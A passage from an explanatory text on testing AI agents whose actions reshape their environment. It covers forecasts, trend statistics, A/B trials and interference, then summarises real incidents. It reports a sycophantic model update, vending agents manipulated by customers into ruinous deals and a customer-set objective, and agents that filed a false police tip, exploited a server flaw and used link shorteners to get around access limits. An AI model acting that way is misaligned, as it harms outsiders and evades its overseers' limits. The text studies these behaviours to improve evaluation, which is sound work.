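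The table gives estimates of quantities from the theory of performative prediction. The decoupled performative risk, DPR(θ, θ′), is the loss of agent θ′ in the environment that θ leaves, where loss is 100 minus the score. The performative risks are DPR(A, A) = 42 and DPR(B, B) = 31, so B is performatively optimal among these two. But B isn't stable. A developer who deploys B and then tests both agents in the current environment will switch to A, because A scores 72 there and B scores 69. After A has changed the environment, it still beats B by 58 to 57, so the developer will keep it. Each comparison is correct, but the developer ends up with a score of 58 instead of 69.

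The definitions from Perdomo and colleagues leave out the audience's memory, and A's environment may be much worse after a year than after 60 days. The tester can save the environment at day 30 and day 60 and check whether the column has settled. Letting B keep running in the environment A left is also worthwhile. If B's score climbs from 57 back towards 69, the damage is reversible. If it stays at 57, replacing A after a bad year won't help much.

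The choice of final score also matters. If it counted clicks, an agent that had replaced its followers with people who click on anything would seem to have improved the environment for everyone. A second table reporting a side effect, such as the share of customers who regret their purchase, would help reveal this problem.

The saved environments are the independent units, so the tester needs several from each agent. With eight per agent and a standard deviation of 6 points among each agent's environments, the 11-point gap has a standard error of 3 points and is unlikely to be due to chance.

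### A forecast from three rounds

A long test is expensive, so it's tempting to predict the outcome from the first few rounds. Suppose an agent's average scores are 50, 60 and 66. If the response is linear and constant, each score follows from the last by

s_{t+1} = a + g·s_t,

where g is the feedback factor, and the tester can calculate where the scores will settle:

1. The changes are 10 and 6, so g = 6/10 = 0.6. This is the same subtraction that gave the feedback strength of a retrained model.
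2. The next changes should be 3.6, 2.16 and so on. Together they add 6 × 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9.
3. The limit is 66 + 9 = 75.

Small errors in the scores have a large effect on the limit. If the second score were 61 instead of 60, the limit would be about 70. If it were 59, the limit would be about 90, and at 58 the two changes would be equal and there would be no limit. The tester should therefore average the scores over many runs before calculating g.

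A delayed harm breaks the forecast even with perfect measurements. Suppose that from round 6, followers who have lost trust begin to leave, and the score drops by a further 4 points each round:

| Round | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 66.0 | 71.8 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| With delayed harm | 66.0 | 71.8 | 69.1 | 62.3 | 54.7 |

The first five rounds match exactly. By round 12 the score is below its starting value.

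The forecast also fails if the response changes. If followers tire of the posts after round 3 and a falls from 30 to 20, the limit drops from 75 to 50. If g rises from 0.6 to 0.7 instead, the limit becomes 100.

The forecast is more useful for checking the later rounds than for replacing them. If the scores differ from the forecast by more than the usual variation between runs, the tester knows roughly when the response changed and which rounds to read.

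### Testing for a trend

Side effects often rise unevenly, so a test needs a rule for what counts as a rise. One option is Kendall's coefficient, which Wan and colleagues used for toxicity. It compares every pair of rounds and ranges from −1, when the side effect falls every round, to 1, when it rises every round.

When nothing is changing, roughly half of runs have a positive coefficient, but the share depends on the number of rounds. With ten rounds and no equal values, it is exactly 50%. With five rounds it is 41%, because the coefficient is zero in 18% of runs. Wan and colleagues also leave out runs in which toxicity never varied, so their percentages describe only the remaining runs.

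The usual p-value for a single run's coefficient assumes that, without a trend, all orderings of the rounds are equally likely. That isn't true of an audience that starts each day where it ended the day before. Trust that wanders at random will often show a strong trend over 60 days, upwards in some runs and downwards in others. The tester should therefore calculate one coefficient per run and test across runs. If it is positive in 15 of 20 runs, the two-sided p-value is 0.04. If it is positive in 12 of 20, the p-value is 0.50, so finding that harm grew in 60% of runs would be very weak evidence of a trend.

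Even across runs, 50% is the right comparison only if nothing else is changing. If complaints rise every December, they will rise in most runs of the idle arm too, so the tester should compare the agent with that arm instead of with 50%.

The coefficient also misses harm when the trend in scores reverses. In the last example, the scores with delayed harm rise by 22 points and then fall by 17, but their coefficient over ten rounds is only −0.16. Plotting every run and reporting the worst round would catch this.

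### What a pass establishes

Suppose the shop's agent completes 20 runs without a serious false claim. An agent that made such claims in 14% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of this result, so 20 clean runs aren't enough to rule out a rate of one in eight with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 clean runs.

Those figures apply only to the conditions of the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that agents exploited flaws more often in longer chains of tasks and on harder tasks. Some models that exploited no flaws on the standard tasks did so on harder versions. Passing a test with patient customers and reliable tools therefore doesn't show how an agent will behave during a week of failed deliveries. The result also depends on simulated followers, who may be more forgiving than real ones.

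A failure can be more informative, because even one run shows that the agent is capable of the behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether the behaviour persists after the tester closes the loophole. If the agent stops making false claims once customers can check the stock, the shop can fix the problem by publishing its stock levels. If the agent instead finds another way to mislead customers, the shop needs a different agent or objective. The survey also recommends reporting the number of independent runs, the rule for what counts as an exploit, and whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code.

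A pass also applies only to the combination of model, instruction and harness that was tested. Gumaan's results show how much the harness alone can matter, so after changing any of the three, the tester should at least repeat the full loop and the idle arm.

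## What small live trials add and what they risk

Real customers may do things that nobody thought to simulate, such as repeatedly trying to talk the agent into giving them a free mug. Developers can learn about these responses only by letting the agent act on real people, so they usually start with a few people to limit the damage.

For the shop, a limited trial might go like this:

1. For a week, the agent drafts posts and the employee approves each one before it goes out.
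2. The platform then picks a tenth of the followers at random and shows them the agent's posts. Everyone else sees the employee's.
3. The owner compares clicks, complaints and refunds between the two groups, and stops the trial if complaints or refunds pass a limit chosen beforehand.
4. If nothing goes wrong, the agent's share of followers rises to a quarter, then a half, then everyone.

An A/B test compares two randomly chosen groups. A seasonal rise in clicks, such as the one in December, affects both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them.

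### When one agent reaches the other's users

An A/B test can mislead if the agent that one group sees also affects the other group. Statisticians call this interference. It is likely here, because the shop's two groups buy from the same shelf and read the same reviews.

Suppose the shop makes 60 mugs a week, agent A writes plain posts and agent B writes urgent ones. If all 1,000 followers saw A's posts, they would want 60 mugs and buy them all. If they all saw B's posts, they would want 90 but could still buy only 60, so switching from A to B adds nothing to sales. In an A/B test, however, B's 500 followers want 45 mugs and order first. A's 500 followers want 30 but find only 15 left, so B appears to sell three times as many mugs as A.

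Interference can also hide harm. Suppose everyone who reads B's posts loses 10 points of trust in the shop. Followers talk to each other, so every follower also loses 10p points, where p is the share who see B's posts. B's readers then lose 10 + 10p points in total, and A's readers lose 10p.

| Share who see B's posts | Trust lost by B's readers | Trust lost by A's readers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
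| 5% | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 100% | 20 | – | – |

A full release lowers trust by 20 points, but the test measures a drop of only 10, whatever the size of the trial. In a smaller trial, A's readers hear less from B's readers, but B's readers also hear less from each other, so the difference between the two groups stays the same.

The column for A's readers shows their loss growing from 0.5 to 5 points as the trial expands, so a developer who runs the trial at two sizes can estimate how much gossip passes between followers. Extending that estimate to a full release assumes that gossip keeps growing in proportion, which may be wrong if a complaint spreads much faster once enough people share it.

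Agents can also interfere with each other through training data. If the developer retrains agents A and B on records from all the followers, A will learn from responses to B's posts.

### Whole communities or alternating weeks

One remedy is to randomize whole communities or markets. Suppose the developer supplies agents to shops in 20 towns, each with 500 followers, and gives agent B to ten towns chosen at random. Everyone in those towns sees B's posts and hears about them from neighbours, so the comparison measures the full loss of 20 points. If a tenth of followers' conversations are with people in other towns, the comparison still measures a loss of about 19 points.

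The cost is precision. Followers in one town share a shop and hear the same news, so their answers are correlated. With a correlation of 0.02 between followers in the same town, the 10,000 followers are worth only

10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.02) ≈ 911

independent ones, by the formula that reduced 60 correlated rounds to about two. A shop with one audience can't use this remedy at all. Online followers also rarely divide into separate towns. A platform could group accounts that often interact, but a few popular accounts may connect all the groups.

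The other remedy is to alternate the agents by week, in random order, so that everyone sees the same agent at any one time. In the mug example, each agent then sells 60 mugs in its weeks, and the test correctly shows no difference. CheckerBoard, the method for detecting a model's influence on its data, uses a similar schedule of alternating decisions. The agents should keep separate notes and post histories, because otherwise each may copy the other.

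The trouble with alternating is carry-over, because followers bring last week's trust into this week. Suppose trust would eventually settle at 80 under A and 60 under B. If trust covers a share k of the remaining distance during each turn, and the agents take turns of equal length, the difference at the end of their turns settles at

20k / (2 − k).

The true difference is 20, and the table shows what a tester would measure:

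| How fast trust moves | One-week turns | Four-week turns |
|---|---|---|
| Half the remaining distance per week | 6.7 | 17.6 |
| A tenth of the remaining distance per week | 1.1 | 4.2 |

Longer turns help, but only 13 four-week turns fit in a year. If angry followers leave for good, even long turns won't fix the comparison, because A starts with the audience that B reduced. Alternating therefore works best for measuring fast effects, such as those on stock and prices, while slow effects on trust need separate communities. A simulation avoids the problem by giving each arm its own copy of the audience.

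### A flattering update that passed its trial

Even a trial without interference can miss a problem if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT passed a live trial, but OpenAI later withdrew it for being sycophantic.

OpenAI says that at the time it tested updates offline for skills such as maths and coding, and for the model's personality. Staff with experience of model behaviour also talked to each new version, and safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could cause. Finally, a small number of users received the update in an A/B test that tracked their ratings, their preferences between answers and their usage.

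Offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

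*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests that a longer trial would have helped, although at least part of the problem didn't need weeks to develop, since OpenAI noticed it within two days of the full release. Users in the trial had probably seen the same flattery and liked it. Randomizing whole communities wouldn't have helped if ratings had remained the main measure. A better check would have been for people outside the trial to grade a sample of the conversations for sycophancy.

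The size of the trial may also have mattered. If one user in 100,000 publishes an alarming conversation, a trial with 10,000 users will probably produce none, while a release to 100 million will produce about 1,000.

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. This gives more weight to people's judgement, the only part of the process that had detected the problem.

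### Vending machines with real customers

A live trial without a comparison group can still show what can go wrong. Andon Labs, the company behind the simulated Vending-Bench, also put agents in charge of seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. According to its *Safety Report* (2025), the machines had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could message them on Slack. No agent made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly helped.

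The real customers could negotiate, unlike the simulated ones in Vending-Bench. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and agreed to sell another a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later calculated that the Happy Hour orders would cost about $493,000 to fulfil, against $40 in revenue, so it consulted Andon Labs and then cancelled orders.

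A customer had also persuaded this agent to include trust and business scores for the customer in every message. Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed far more focused on raising these scores than on making a profit. The customer had in effect given it a new objective, which can't happen in a simulation where customers only decide how many cans to buy.

The trial also revealed a feedback loop that didn't depend on customers. Some agents' language became more grandiose as they read their own and each other's messages. When staff were slow to handle some refunds, an agent acting as chief executive filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear" payment crisis. In extreme cases, agents became so focused on the supposed emergency that they stopped using their tools efficiently.

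These results don't show how often an ordinary shop would have such problems. On most days, several people at each site tried to trick the agent, which is good for finding weaknesses but unlike normal trade. Reminders from staff and friendly customers helped agents stick to their profit goal, so the results reflect that help as well as the agents' own behavior. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

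The trial's small size made supervision easier. Staff could read almost every customer conversation, while other language models monitored the rest of the agents' output in short, overlapping sections. Those models often failed to distinguish true claims from false ones, so Andon Labs also had a reasoning model review longer stretches of the history. Staff also checked at least some outgoing emails. When a customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on new algorithms, the agent tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped the message.

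### Agents that run the experiments

In *AgentX* (2026), live trials are part of the agents' work. The system, which the video platform Kuaishou uses to improve its recommender, repeats a cycle:

1. One agent proposes a change, drawing on records of earlier experiments.
2. If the proposal passes human review and technical checks, a second agent writes the code.
3. A third agent runs an A/B test on real users and recommends keeping the change, extending the test or discarding the change.
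4. The system records the result, including the reason for any failure, for use in later proposals.

The system performs in-context optimization with real viewers as the environment. Over three weeks, three copies of it produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review and 100 reached users. Ten qualified for full release. The eight changes to the main video feed raised time spent in the app by a total of 0.561%.

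Some of that gain may be luck. At the usual 5% significance level, 100 useless changes would produce two or three significant improvements by chance. *AgentX* also requires a minimum effect, but choosing the best results tends to overstate their size. The gains also may not add up when all the changes run together. Kuaishou could check the total gain by withholding all ten changes from a random group of users for several months.

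The system lets agents change only approved settings, and it tries each change on a small share of traffic before spreading it. Each part of the business also has guardrails, which are metrics that a change shouldn't damage. A composite score weighs several business objectives, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Severe damage blocks a change, while moderate damage sends it to a review that can still approve it if the benefit is large enough.

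These guardrails protect viewers only as far as the chosen metrics reflect their interests. In one test, the agents promoted videos that people tended to share, save or replay. Watch time per person rose by 0.034%, but the number of active devices fell by 0.023%, and measures of variety also fell slightly. The evaluation agent judged the change too noisy, and the system revised it to filter out low-quality videos and adjust for how active each viewer was. The second version raised watch time by 0.071% while the guardrail metrics stayed stable, so the safeguards did lead to an improvement. However, *AgentX* gives no variety figures for the second version, and watch time doesn't measure whether viewers were glad they watched more.

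Kuaishou assigns experiments to separate groups of users so that the experiments don't affect each other's results. But the people who make the videos can still cause interference. If creators notice that shareable videos get more views, they will make more of them, and both groups will see those videos. This response could take months, so a short A/B test would miss most of it.

Even a platform this large can run only a limited number of live experiments. About 65% of the 268 rejected ideas were turned down because of conflicts over the settings they needed, such as another experiment already using them. Simulations could help developers decide which ideas to test live.

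### Harm to people outside the trial

Office workers who message a vending agent know that they are dealing with one, but an agent with internet access can also affect people who have nothing to do with the trial. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, including this one. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

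Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after that, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool that fetches webpages.

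Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that they had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the incidents described in its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those incidents, Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during what it had been told was a simulation.

Anthropic then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Anthropic found the new cases in a review that began in July. The company also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as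 searching and using a computer.

Tests like the one in Philadelphia probably lose little from the suspension. That task needed realistic webpages, but the tip didn't need to reach a detective. A copy of the site with a form that doesn't send anything would have revealed the same behaviour. Blocking forms on live sites would protect less, because agents can also do harm while fetching information, as the cases of restricted data show.

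Other tests lose more realism when they use a copy of the environment. A copied website goes out of date, and a copied supplier doesn't answer emails unless the tester simulates the replies. If real responses matter, the tester can recruit people who agree to deal with the agent, as Andon Labs did. But these volunteers may be more curious or forgiving than the public, which would make the test less realistic.

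Live trials are also a poor way to look for rare harms. If an agent submits something harmful once in every 10,000 actions, a tester needs about 30,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and over that many actions it will happen three times on average. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and nobody notices for 81 days, it will happen about 16 times. A sealed simulation is a safer place to look for such behaviour. Live trials are better suited to studying common reactions, such as whether followers get tired of the agent's posts. Someone should review the agent's actions every day while a live trial runs.
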